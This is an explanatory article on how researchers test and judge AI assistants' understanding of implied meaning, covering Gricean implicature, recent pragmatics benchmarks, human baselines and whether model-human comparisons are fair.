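# How people judge AI assistants' grasp of implied meaning, and whether they judge it fairly

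## What does it mean for an assistant to understand what you meant, and who judges it?

People often mean more than they say and rely on the listener to work out the rest. Pragmatics, the branch of linguistics and philosophy that studies how listeners do this, now also covers AI assistants. These assistants run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. An assistant has pragmatic competence to the extent that it can work out what a speaker means from words and context, and reply in a way that suits the situation. Researchers measure this competence with tests and human ratings, and the design of either can make a model seem more or less competent than it is.

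Suppose somebody types "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" to an assistant. The message describes a problem but contains no question, no "please" and no mention of help. On a literal reading, which takes the words at face value, an adequate reply would be "That sounds frustrating. Older laptops often slow down." Most people would instead take the message as a request for help. A helpful reply would suggest freeing some disk space and installing any pending updates, and might ask whether the crashes happen in one program or in all of them. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, use the sentence as an example of an implied request for guidance, which they separate from implied questions and from expressions of feeling.

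### How a hearer gets from words to meaning

The usual explanation comes from the philosophy of language. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, treated conversation as a joint effort in which the participants recognise some common purpose, however loose. They therefore expect one another to contribute what that purpose requires at each stage. Grice named this expectation the cooperative principle and spelled it out in four groups of maxims:

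- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes being brief and orderly and avoiding ambiguity.

Grice thought of these as features of rational cooperation in general. A person mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. People seem to hold machines to similar expectations. In *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens*, Panfili, Duman and colleagues (2021) recorded people talking to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, in 2019. When one participant asked about different kinds of bananas, Alexa named only red bananas. The participant rated the answer two out of five and complained that it should have included three or four kinds. In Grice's terms, this is a complaint about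 Quantity.

A speaker who quietly breaks a maxim will probably mislead the hearer. A speaker can also flout a maxim, which means breaking it so openly that the hearer is bound to notice. If the hearer has no reason to think the speaker has stopped cooperating, the hearer looks for a further meaning that would make the remark a proper contribution. This further meaning is an implicature, which the speaker conveys without saying it and the hearer infers from context.

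In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb replies, "I have to work."

1. Barb has said only that she has to work. Alan did not ask about that, so her reply looks like a breach of Relation.
2. Alan has no reason to think that Barb is refusing to cooperate, so he presumes that she is trying to answer him.
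3. Alan knows that a person cannot easily work and be at a party at the same time. Her reply is relevant if she believes that she is not going.
4. Barb knows that Alan can work this out, and she has done nothing to stop him.
5. Alan concludes that Barb means she is not going.

People normally take these steps instantly and without noticing. The steps still matter because most of them draw on something outside the words. If Alan had asked what Barb was doing today, the same reply would have conveyed that she was going to work, and nothing about a party. If she had added that she might be able to leave early, she would have removed the implicature without contradicting herself. The message about the laptop is similar, because it would be strange to report a fault to an assistant without wanting something done about it.

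But the reasoning does not always lead to one answer. In Grice's opening example, a man has just started work at a bank, and a friend remarks that he hasn't been to prison yet. The friend may mean that the man is easily tempted, or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice accepted that when several explanations would make a remark cooperative, the implicature is indeterminate between them. Later critics, whose case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, add that the same steps yield implicatures that nobody draws. "Some athletes smoke" commonly conveys that not all of them do. By parallel reasoning, it should also convey that it is false that several do, but it doesn't. Grice's scheme therefore explains an interpretation well once people have agreed on it, but is much less reliable for finding one, so anyone who writes a test with one correct answer per question has to find that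 answer some other way.

### Indirect requests, presupposition, irony and politeness

An indirect request is one that a speaker makes by way of some other act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the standard example, "Can you pass the salt?", which has the form of a question about ability but which nearly everyone treats as a request. It is a request only if the speaker intends it as one and the audience has a feasible way of discerning that intention. A dinner guest who remarks on the fine weather while privately hoping for the salt has not requested it. Likewise, a user cannot fairly complain that an assistant missed a wish if the message gave no sign of it.

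A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "China has stopped stockpiling metals", an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), takes for granted that China used to stockpile them. Barb could withdraw her implicature with a further remark, but a speaker who says this about China would sound incoherent if they then denied that China had ever stockpiled metals. The assumption typically remains when the speaker turns the sentence into a question. An assistant that explains why China stopped has accepted that China used to stockpile metals, and a competent one would notice if that were false.

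With irony, the speaker says one thing and means something like its opposite. A truck driver stuck in a blizzard tells his dispatcher, "The weather's lovely." Grice explained irony as a flouting of Quality, in which the remark is so plainly false that the hearer looks for a related proposition and settles on the nearest one, its opposite. But a dispatcher in a sunny city who doesn't know about the blizzard may take the driver at his word and expect the truck on time. An assistant that receives typed text is often in the same position, because it can't hear the speaker's tone of voice or see his surroundings.

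Politeness concerns how a speaker treats the listener while getting a message across. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) uses a distinction from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. Positive politeness affirms the listener through compliments or expressions of interest, such as "I love your creativity here" followed by a suggestion. Negative politeness reduces the imposition on the listener through hedging and indirectness, as in "I'm somewhat concerned that this approach might not be optimal." Both sentences can introduce the same criticism, but where people expect warmth, the hedged version may seem cold or insincere even if its content is right.

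### Listening and speaking

An assistant has to handle these phenomena both as a listener, recovering what the user meant, and as a speaker, wording a reply that suits the user and the occasion. It can do one well and the other badly. For example, it could correctly classify the laptop message as a request for guidance and then answer with a lecture on memory architecture.

Most tests assess the model only as a listener, asking it to classify an utterance, rate it or pick its meaning from several options. According to *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026), researchers often treat results from one role, listening or speaking, as evidence of general competence without checking that they carry over to the other.

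Testing a speaker is harder. Zhao and Hawkins did it in two experiments, using scenarios in which one character gives feedback on another's performance, such as a piano piece. In one, the models chose from eight phrases that combined "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". Their choices could be compared exactly with those people had made from the same eight phrases, but people don't normally choose feedback from a fixed list. In the other, models and people wrote their own feedback. This is much closer to what an assistant usually does, but someone has to read and judge the replies because they can't be scored against a list of correct answers.

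### Four judges

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and its **answer key** is a list of correct answers that researchers fix in advance. The key treats every model alike, but its answers depend on how the researchers chose them. They may rely on their own view of what an utterance means, or use the modal answer, the interpretation that more people chose than any other. Hota and Jokinen used the modal answer. They asked 51 people to sort 30 messages into the study's three classes. For the typical message, about 72% of people agreed on the most popular class. For the most ambiguous message, only 43% (22 people) did, so most participants had chosen a different class from the "correct" one. Hota and Jokinen do not present their labels as a universal ground truth, and these figures support that caution.

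A rater scores or compares responses, usually to somebody else's request. Raters can consider the whole reply, including its tone, and can credit a good answer that is missing from an answer key. But they cannot look up what the user meant. They judge the reply against their own interpretation of the request, so a rater who reads the request literally will tend to reward a literal reply. Often there is no user to ask. Hota and Jokinen wrote their 30 messages themselves, so the message about a broken laptop had no real sender whose intention could settle a doubtful case. Researchers can reduce this problem by supplying the missing context. Most of Zhao and Hawkins's scenarios specify whether the speaker wants to be informative, kind or both.

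The user who made a request knows what it was for, which no other judge does, but may not know much about its subject. A user's score is therefore good evidence of whether the reply felt like an answer, but poor evidence of whether it was true. In Panfili and colleagues' Alexa study, participants scored their own exchanges. One asked for the highest point in the Seattle area and gave Alexa five out of five for replying that the highest point in Seattle is Mount Rainier, although the mountain is about three hours' drive from the city. Another asked about the weather in Mordor, unaware that it is a fictional country in *The Lord of the Rings*. Alexa misheard and gave a forecast for Vidor, Texas, and the participant gave this a five too. The researchers had supplied the topics, so even these users' purposes were not entirely their own.

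An LLM judge is a language model used in place of a human rater. It receives the same text a rater would and has no better access to the user's intention. It has to work out what the request meant before it can tell whether another model understood it, so its verdict also tests its own understanding. If both models misread the request in the same way, the judge will accept the mistaken response.

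These judges give different kinds of results. An answer key gives a percentage of correct answers. Raters, users and LLM judges may rate each response separately on a numerical scale. Hota and Jokinen had people score responses from one to five for relevance and for overall quality. Such scores show roughly how good a response seemed, but people use scales differently. Panfili and colleagues told participants only that one was worst and five was best, so people with the same opinion of a response could have given it different scores.

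In a forced choice, the judge sees two responses and must pick one. This removes differences in how people use numbers, but it hides how strongly the judge preferred the chosen response. A judge who finds both responses useless still has to choose, and that choice counts as much as an enthusiastic one. Researchers usually summarise forced choices as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges preferred one model's response, or one version of a response, to another. In an experiment by Hota and Jokinen, people compared ordinary responses with responses that a model wrote after receiving a short description of the kind of intent behind the message. They chose the responses written with the description in 196 of 290 comparisons, a win rate of 67.6%, where 50% would mean no preference. The ten pairs of responses came from cases in which earlier ratings had differed by more than two points,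 so the win rate would probably have been lower for pairs drawn at random.

### What a fair judgement requires

"Fair" can mean three different things when people judge a model's grasp of meaning.

One requirement is that researchers who compare models with people give both the same questions, context and instructions. Hota and Jokinen met much of this requirement by giving the human participants and the models brief definitions of the three classes and withholding the detailed rules from both. If only the models had received the rules, a higher score for them would have been little evidence of competence.

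A fair test also needs a defensible standard of correctness. The words and context should support the answer marked correct, and a reasonable alternative should not count as an error. Giving people and models identical questions does not ensure this, because the test can still mark a sensible interpretation wrong for both.

In the remaining sense, a judgement is fair if it depends on whether the reply shows an understanding of the request. It should stay the same if only the source label (the statement that a person or an AI wrote the text) changes. It should also not depend on surface features such as length, formatting or a confident tone, which a judge can see without checking the content.

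Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, describes two opposite mistakes in judging whether a machine understands. Anthropomorphism is crediting a machine with more understanding than it has. The classic case is ELIZA, a 1960s program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords and turning the user's phrases back into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, reported that after a few exchanges with it, his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room. Chauvinism is refusing to credit a machine with understanding no matter what it does. Bonard gave ChatGPT-3.5 a small puzzle like Grice's, in which someone asks whether Joe brought beer to the party and is told that he forgot his wallet. The model correctly inferred that Joe had probably brought none. One reader will see comprehension in that answer and another a lucky guess.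 Bonard proposes testing machines with the kinds of experiments psychologists use to establish such abilities in people, instead of relying on impressions from conversation.

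## How well do current models recover implied meaning?

The best models of 2026 almost always choose the right interpretation of short stories that researchers write to test for implied meaning. Models do less well on real conversation and on questions that researchers selected for difficulty, and weaker models do much worse.

The most recent studies cover models such as Gemini-3.5-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. None of these studies includes GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, the strongest public models at the end of 2026, so the best assistants may now do better than these results suggest.

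### From short stories to television

In *PILAPS* (November 2026), Cao, Korhonen and Liu gave eight models 1,886 multiple-choice questions, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. The questions cover eight phenomena: indirect requests, irony, flouted maxims, indirect answers to yes/no questions, metaphor, humour, deceit, and whether two sentences make a coherent story.

In each language, 165 questions use short texts that researchers wrote for testing. In one, John wins a race by a wide margin, and his friend laughs and says, "You are so slow!" The model must choose among four meanings: John is an outstanding runner, he is a bad runner, he needs new running shoes, or he needs a new computer. Another 718 questions give a brief exchange, such as "Are you a morning person?" and "I'm more of a night owl", and the model decides whether the reply means yes or no.

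The last 60 come from television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. Cao and colleagues condensed the scenes and changed the characters' names to make models less likely to recognise the source, but otherwise kept the dialogue. In one scene, a man with a stiff neck is considering a massage and says he relishes "the thought of a stranger covering my body with oil". The correct option is that the idea repels him, and the literal option is that he looks forward to it.

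Every model did worse on the dialogue than on the short texts. In English, Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash fell from 97.5% to 86.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B, an older model from Meta, fell from 78.3% to 46.6%. The dialogue averages include the yes/no exchanges, where a model can score 50% by guessing. The television scenes have four or five options each, and ten native speakers of each language also answered them, so they make a better comparison:

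| Correct answers on television scenes (%) | English humour | English irony | English maxims | Chinese humour | Chinese irony | Chinese maxims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.0 | 85.0 | 79.0 | 66.5 | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 78.3 | 95.0 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.7 | 85.0 | 65.0 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 88.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.7 | 48.3 | 46.7 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 23.3 |
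| Average of eight models | 41.7 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 42.3 | 52.3 | 49.0 |

Gemini-3.5-Flash beat the human average in five of the six columns. The average model was far behind, but half of the eight models were small, with under ten billion parameters. Each column has only 20 questions, so each question is worth five points, and Gemini's lead over people on English irony amounts to two questions.

The language of the conversation also mattered, and English results alone would have hidden a gap between two groups of models. Across the whole test, the four models from developers working mainly in English averaged 66% in English and 56% in Chinese, while the four Chinese models averaged 67% in English and 71% in Chinese.

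On the television scenes, literal readings made up a larger share of models' errors than of people's for all three phenomena in both languages. On English irony, they accounted for 54% of models' errors and 45% of people's. On Chinese irony, the figures were 76% and 15%, but people made only about 20 errors there, so their 15% is three answers. Cao and colleagues suggest that models choose literal options because these share so much of their meaning with the original remark.

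These scores come from models that answered more or less immediately. Many recent models can work through a problem in writing before they answer, which developers call reasoning or thinking. Cao and colleagues turned this feature off or kept it to a minimum so that they could compare three ways of prompting: asking for the answer directly, asking the model to think step by step first, and asking it to first consider what the speaker thinks, feels or wants.

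Step-by-step prompting helped most on the yes/no exchanges, by about 4.5 percentage points. Asking about the speaker's state of mind helped most on the television scenes, by about 4.6 points. Gemini-3.5-Flash did slightly worse with either prompt. Literal readings made up a smaller share of the errors with the prompt about the speaker, and a slightly larger share with step-by-step prompting. But avoiding the literal reading did not always lead a model to the right one. The remaining errors shifted towards other wrong interpretations, particularly on the short texts.

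### The same question in different situations

A model can also read more into a remark than the speaker meant. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, May 2026) tested for this by keeping the wording of a question fixed and changing the situation. When a stern father asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is playing a video game, he is telling her to stop and do it. When a panicked student asks her classmates the same question, she is letting them know that she hasn't done hers.

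Arai and Ren wrote 30 everyday questions, then had GPT-4o expand them to 300 and invent situations that gave each question different meanings. Each test item has a question, one situation and five possible meanings. The wrong options are meanings the question would have in another situation or with no context, so a model cannot find the answer from the wording alone. Arai and Ren then showed the items to 62 people and kept the 819 on which at least four out of five agreed.

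On the 400 hardest items, people averaged about 89% and most of the twelve models scored around 60%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest among the models at 67%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 65%. GPT-5 and GPT-4o both scored 62%, and the small GPT-5-Nano scored 45%.

The gap comes partly from how Arai and Ren chose the items. GPT-4o scored 82% on the full set. On the hard items, people's interpretation matched the meaning GPT-4o had originally written only 27% of the time, and any model that interprets situations much as GPT-4o does would tend to fail on the rest. The human score was also bound to be high, because Arai and Ren had discarded the items on which people disagreed. The 400 items are therefore better evidence of where models and people differ than of how often they do.

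Models tended to choose a harsher reading than people did. In one item, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this to mean "I will help you, don't worry," while a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Arai and Ren think the model interpreted "confidently" as condescending, whereas people gave more weight to the sibling relationship and the younger one's need for help.

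Models also read too much into neutral details. In another item, a parent who ignored a child's request for louder music now asks, with a sheepish expression, for the volume to be lowered. People understood this as a request to turn the music down, but a model chose the interpretation that the parent was apologising for not having considered the child's love of music. That reading is compatible with the scene but requires assumptions that most listeners would not make. An assistant with these tendencies could mistake a curt but neutral question for a complaint and apologise.

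Arai and Ren tried telling models to interpret speakers charitably, to ignore details that had no clear bearing on the question, or to consider the literal question before adding the context. Such instructions raised GPT-5-Nano's score on the full set from 41% to 73%, and the last kind helped most. The instructions made little difference to the larger models.

### Taking back what was implied

A speaker can withdraw an implicature, as Barb could by adding that she might leave work early. An assistant therefore has to notice an implied meaning and drop it if the speaker withdraws it. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, July 2026) tested both abilities with ImplicatureX, a set of 271 items. In one item, the remark "We're close to the golf course" implies that the speaker's household plays golf near home. The speaker then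 withdraws this by adding, "Unfortunately the house is taking up time."

People rated how likely the implied statement was, on a scale from one to seven, either with or without the cancelling remark. The models had to label the statement true or false, and the researchers measured how much probability each model gave to "true". A model recognised an implicature if it favoured "true" after the original remark. It recognised the cancellation if that probability then fell. The table gives results for people and for GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched on:

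| Kind of item | People: recognised implicature (%) | People: recognised both (%) | GPT-5.4: recognised implicature (%) | GPT-5.4: recognised both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some", implying "not all" | 100 | 100 | 83 | 80 |
| Implied causes in newspaper articles | 90 | 90 | 84 | 81 |
| Invented two-line exchanges | 91 | 90 | 81 | 76 |
| Hints in real telephone conversations | 78 | 72 | 44 | 34 |

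People and models both scored lowest on real telephone conversations, but the models' scores dropped much more. With reasoning turned on, Qwen 3 32B, an open model from China, recognised both the hint and its cancellation in 40% of these items.

However, the recognition scores partly reflect how readily a model answers "true", because that was the correct answer to every item. Without reasoning, Qwen 3 0.6B recognised none of the 271 implicatures, which suggests that it tended to answer "false" whatever the remark was. Qwen 3 4B scored 78% on the telephone conversations, matching people, while the much larger Qwen 3 32B scored 48%. The smaller model is unlikely to be that much better at recognising implied meaning.

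The "some" items have a related problem, because a model can get a perfect score on them without interpreting anything a speaker said. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B accepted every "some, but not all" interpretation even when the researchers removed the remark and its context.

The lowest figures for GPT-5.4 are also open to doubt. The researchers could read exact probabilities from the open models, but they had to estimate those of the GPT models from ten answers per question. If GPT-5.4 answered "false" all ten times before the cancelling remark, its estimated probability of "true" could not fall any further. Even when it could fall, ten answers might not reveal a small change. This may help explain why GPT-5.4 recognised only 36% of the cancellations in telephone conversations, against 84% for Qwen 3 32B. But no model reached the human score for recognising both, so the evidence for a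 gap between models and people does not depend on GPT alone.

Some of the failures had little to do with implied meaning. The researchers also tried follow-up remarks that denied the implied statement outright. These raised the scores, but outside the "some" items, most models still did not lower the probability they gave that statement every time. This suggests trouble with negation, which would hurt a model's score on this test even if it understood implied meaning well.

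### Why the tests disagree

The choice of models explains much of the difference. On the English short texts in PILAPS, scores ran from 57% for the smallest Llama to 97% for Gemini-3.5-Flash, with the same questions and prompts. An average over many models is therefore a poor guide to any particular assistant. *You Really Didn't Get That?* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on indirect and playful comments from Chinese websites. The models averaged 69%, a figure with the same limitation, while people scored 91%.

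The source of the language also matters, though natural language is not always difficult for models. The "some" items in ImplicatureX were easier than the hints that were so hard for models, even though both come from the same collection of telephone calls, because "some" nearly always implies the same thing, whereas a remark about a golf course could imply many things or nothing. Online comments are difficult in a similar way. Hong and colleagues found that models often detected that a comment was ironic or playful but misidentified how it worked or its purpose in the exchange.

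Length alone seems to matter less. When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues compared each item's length with Llama 3.3 70B's answers, they found mostly weak relationships that could have been due to chance. Cao and colleagues suggest that longer dialogue may be difficult because the clues are scattered across several turns, but no one has isolated that effect here.

The same inference can be easy or hard depending on the wrong options offered with it. A model can rule out the option that John needs a new computer without understanding his friend's joke. DRInQ prevents this because each of its wrong options would be right in some other situation.

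Reasoning can raise or lower scores. When Qwen3-8B was allowed to reason briefly, its acceptance of the "some, but not all" interpretations in ImplicatureX fell from 100% to 80%, while its recognition of their cancellation rose from 83% to 96%. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reproduced this pattern, with acceptance falling from 100% to 65% and recognition of cancellation rising from 46% to 94%. In strict logic, "some" is compatible with "all", and a model that reasons seems more likely to choose the strict reading. Yet reasoning improved accuracy on indirect yes/no answers, which have no such literal reading. Claude Opus 4.8 moved slightly towards the implied reading, though results for the Claude models depended on question format.

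The instructions in a prompt can determine whether a model appears to match people at understanding implied meaning. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) put a summary of Grice's theory into the prompt and asked models to reason from it. Accuracy rose by up to 9.6 percentage points, with the largest gain for irony, and GPT-4o's score rose above the human score. The models had not learned anything new from examples, so their lower scores under ordinary prompts understated what they could do.

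### How the ability developed

Two studies from 2023 shaped this research. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis et al.) used the yes/no exchanges that PILAPS later borrowed. People averaged 86%, while GPT-4 averaged about 82%, or 86.5% when the prompt included worked examples with reasoning. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu et al.) used short texts, which PILAPS also borrowed. The largest models came close to people on deceit and indirect requests but had more trouble with humour and flouted maxims.

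Much smaller models can now match people on these tests. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave extra training to Qwen3-14B, a model small enough to run on a single powerful computer. It scored 85.8% on the short texts (people scored 86.4%) and 86.5% on the yes/no exchanges (people scored 86.2%). Researchers have since looked for material that models still get wrong, such as sitcom dialogue or the hard items in DRInQ, so published results can keep showing a gap even if models are improving rapidly.

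Models' ability to recover implied meaning develops over several stages of training. A base model has only learned to predict the text in a very large collection. Developers usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then adjust it towards the answers that judges prefer. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared models at each stage. They gave each model two replies to the same remark and asked why a speaker might choose one over the other. For example, someone who is asked "Are you going to the gym?" might admit to having been lazy lately, or might reply, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the second is a joke that suits people who know each other well.

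GPT-4.1 scored the explanations out of ten by comparing them with reference explanations that GPT-4o had written and people had checked. Base models with seven or eight billion parameters scored about six, and models generally scored eight or more after the final stage of training. When GPT-4.1 compared versions of the smallest OLMo-2 model, the fine-tuned version beat the base model in 73% of comparisons, and the final version beat the fine-tuned one in 80%. But the largest OLMo-2 base model beat its fine-tuned version in 57% of comparisons.

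Later training also teaches a model to write clear, well-organised explanations, so part of this gain may be in how well the model explains its answers. The yes/no exchanges avoid this problem because the model only has to choose an answer. On those, Yu and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo-2-32B scored 75.5%, while Ruis and colleagues had recorded 57.7% for the base version of GPT-3, even though GPT-3 is more than five times the size of OLMo-2-32B. This is good evidence that base models have improved, and Yu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to more and better training text.

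Park and colleagues used more specific extra training, in which the model wrote its own practice questions and learned to work out what a speaker would probably have said if they had meant something else. If John's friend had really meant to call him slow, for example, they probably wouldn't have done so just after he won a race. On the short texts, this training cut literal errors from 30 to 15 and failures to grasp the speaker's purpose from 40 to 22, but it did not reduce the number of unsupported inferences.

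## Are models and people compared on equal terms?

Most of the studies above report a model's score beside a score for people. The gap between the two scores depends on who decided which answers were right and on whether the people and the models took the same test.

### Who decides which reading is right?

In the simplest kind of answer key, the correct answer is the meaning the researcher had in mind when writing the remark. Kang (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, used such a key for 36 short items, each with two possible interpretations. Twenty native speakers of English chose the intended interpretation 99% of the time for sarcastic remarks, but only 79% of the time for items about causes, such as "The intruders were the reason behind the passing of the victims." According to Kang, a speaker who says this instead of using the word "killed" is hinting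 at something more.

Kang counts the other fifth of the answers as errors. But the wordy version may not reliably hint at anything, in which case those participants made no mistake. Research that Kang cites had already found that adults interpret this kind of wording less consistently than they interpret "some" or a number. Scoring answers against the intended meaning therefore can't distinguish a hard item from a badly chosen one.

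Expert answer keys can also differ from ordinary speakers' judgments. The clearest evidence concerns grammar, not implied meaning. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) asked 120 people to rate seven sentences that another research group had labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. People gave "More people have been to Russia than I have", labelled ungrammatical, an average of 4.85 out of seven, but gave "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack", labelled grammatical, 1.44. Judged by the labels, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had failed on most of the seven sentences, but on five of them the models had given the same verdict as the people.

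Some researchers treat ordinary readers' most common answer as the correct one. That answer alone doesn't show how much the readers disagreed, so a careful study also reports a measure of agreement.

### How a model can beat the average reader

When Hota and Jokinen had 51 people sort 30 messages into three classes, they measured agreement with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. It works in three steps:

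1. For each message, take every possible pair of participants and find the share of pairs who chose the same class. The average over the 30 messages was 0.612.
2. Work out how often pairs would agree if everyone ignored the messages and picked classes at random, in the proportions in which participants used them overall. With three equally popular classes, this would be a third. The published figures imply 0.338.
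3. Divide the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible: (0.612 − 0.338) / (1 − 0.338) = 0.414.

A kappa of 0 means that people agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agreed. Correcting for chance matters most when one class is very common. If there are two classes and 90% of labels fall into one of them, people who label at random in those proportions will agree 82% of the time, but their kappa will be 0.

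Hota and Jokinen describe 0.414 as moderate agreement. On the most ambiguous message, fewer than half of the participants chose the most common class, and any two participants were about as likely to agree as if they had guessed.

The models then sorted the same messages. GPT-4o matched the modal answer on 26 of the 30, GPT-4 on 22, Mistral 7B on 16, Llama 2 on 15 and GPT-3.5 on 10, the average for random guessing. All five are old models, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But GPT-4o's result shows a general problem with using people's modal answer as the key. The pairwise agreement implies that the average participant matched that answer on between 19 and 23 messages, fewer than GPT-4o, even though the participants' own answers determined the key.

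A model can match the majority label more often than the people whose votes produced it. Suppose three people each label three messages, and each makes one unusual choice, on a different message. The majority label is the usual one every time, but each person matches it only twice. Anyone who always gives the most popular answer matches it all three times. Voting cancels out individual quirks, and a model trained on the writing of very many people may have few quirks of its own.

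GPT-4o's 26 matches are therefore good evidence that it could predict the most common reading of these messages. This is useful because an assistant that knows nothing about a user has to start from that reading. The score does not show that GPT-4o understood people better than they understand one another, because the messages had no real senders whose intentions could be checked against its answers. If people who sent the most ambiguous message varied in what they meant as much as readers varied in how they interpreted it, an assistant that chose the most common reading would be wrong about that message more than half the time.

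Which model does better depends on how the same data are scored. Hota and Jokinen also used R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, to measure how well each model's scores for a class tracked the share of people who chose that class across messages. GPT-4 did better than GPT-4o on all three classes: 0.89 against 0.61 for requests for information, 0.71 against 0.69 for requests for guidance, and 0.97 against 0.82 for expressions of feeling. So GPT-4 was better at predicting how people's choices would be divided, although GPT-4o was better at identifying the most popular class. An assistant needs to predict how readings will be divided to notice that a message is ambiguous.

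### Which people set the standard?

The most common answer to a test question depends on who was asked. Kang cites studies of children, adults and second-language learners who differ in how they interpret implicatures, and people who share a language may still differ in what they expect from a polite speaker. Even one person's reading changes with the relationship between the speakers. Park, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Competence Evaluation of Large Language Models for the Korean Language*, give the example "There's pizza in the fridge." This is an invitation when said to a hungry friend, but it may mean "I won't cook dinner for you" when one partner says it to the other after an argument. If a test doesn't specify the relationship, readers assume one from their own experience, and an answer key based on their responses partly reflects that experience.

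Human baselines often come from only a few people. *PUB*, a benchmark by Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues (2024), has about 28,000 questions on 14 tasks, including indirect answers, sarcasm and presupposition. The human score comes from three people per task, who each answered 100 questions. They were fluent English speakers who had graduated from a technical university that taught in English. Sravanthi and colleagues say the score does not represent expert performance. With so few people, one who was tired or had misunderstood the instructions could move the average by several points.

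People saw the same prompt that the models received when given no worked examples. For several tasks, however, the published score for each model is its highest across different methods, with or without examples, so the models had several chances at a suitable format while people had only one. This helped the models, so it cannot explain why people still scored higher on PUB. The models, which included Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are now several generations old.

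An unsuitable baseline can also make a model look better than it is. In a 2023 comparison by Bojić and colleagues, GPT-4 beat the human average. Park and colleagues object that the comparison had only twenty items and that its human participants were not native speakers of English.

### When a low score hides an ability

Even a perfect answer key gives only a score, and researchers usually want to know about the ability behind it. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applies a version of this distinction to comparisons of people and machines, in which competence is a system's internal knowledge and performance is the behaviour that expresses it. A student can do well in an exam by cheating, without competence, or know the material but panic and do badly.

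In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions, because talk of a machine's "knowledge" may assume too much. They observe that psychologists who study people use the distinction between competence and performance to look for both hidden ability behind failure and hidden shortcuts behind success. With language models, researchers mostly look for the shortcuts.

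Millière and Rathkopf see this lopsidedness as a sign of anthropocentric bias, which means holding models to human standards without justifying those standards. One form they describe is assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested, when something unrelated to that ability may have caused the failure. The other is dismissing a model's successful method because people would use a different one.

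Their main example of an unrelated obstacle comes from research on nested sentences, in which a verb has to agree with a noun many words earlier. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people outperformed language models on these sentences. In 2023, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When he put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The original gap therefore reflected differences in preparation as well as in grammatical ability.

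Limits on computation can also be an obstacle, for example when a model has to answer without reasoning first. Answers that a network memorised earlier in training can interfere with a general method it has learned.

It is not always obvious which skills are unrelated to the ability being tested. Researchers have tested models on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", then repeated them with the alphabet scrambled. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse on the scrambled version and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that this version requires counting along an unfamiliar alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. People also have to count, but they can look back at the alphabet as they go.

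A critic could fairly object that researchers can always explain away a failure by finding some obstacle after the fact. They can settle the question by removing the suspected obstacle, keeping the rest of the task the same, and seeing whether the score rises, as Lampinen's experiment did. But the hidden ability may not matter to someone choosing an assistant, because an assistant that could have understood a request but didn't has still given a bad answer.

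Millière and Rathkopf call the other form of the bias mechanistic chauvinism. It is narrower than the chauvinism Bonard described because it concerns only how a model reaches its answers. Suppose a model adds numbers correctly by a method that no person uses. They argue that the model can add if the method works for numbers it has never seen, but not if it only looks up sums it has memorised. On this view, the test of understanding is whether success carries over to new cases. Millière and Rathkopf accept people as the place to start looking, but they do not require every competent system to meet the same conditions as people, though someone might object that people are the only undisputed language users and so the only yardstick.

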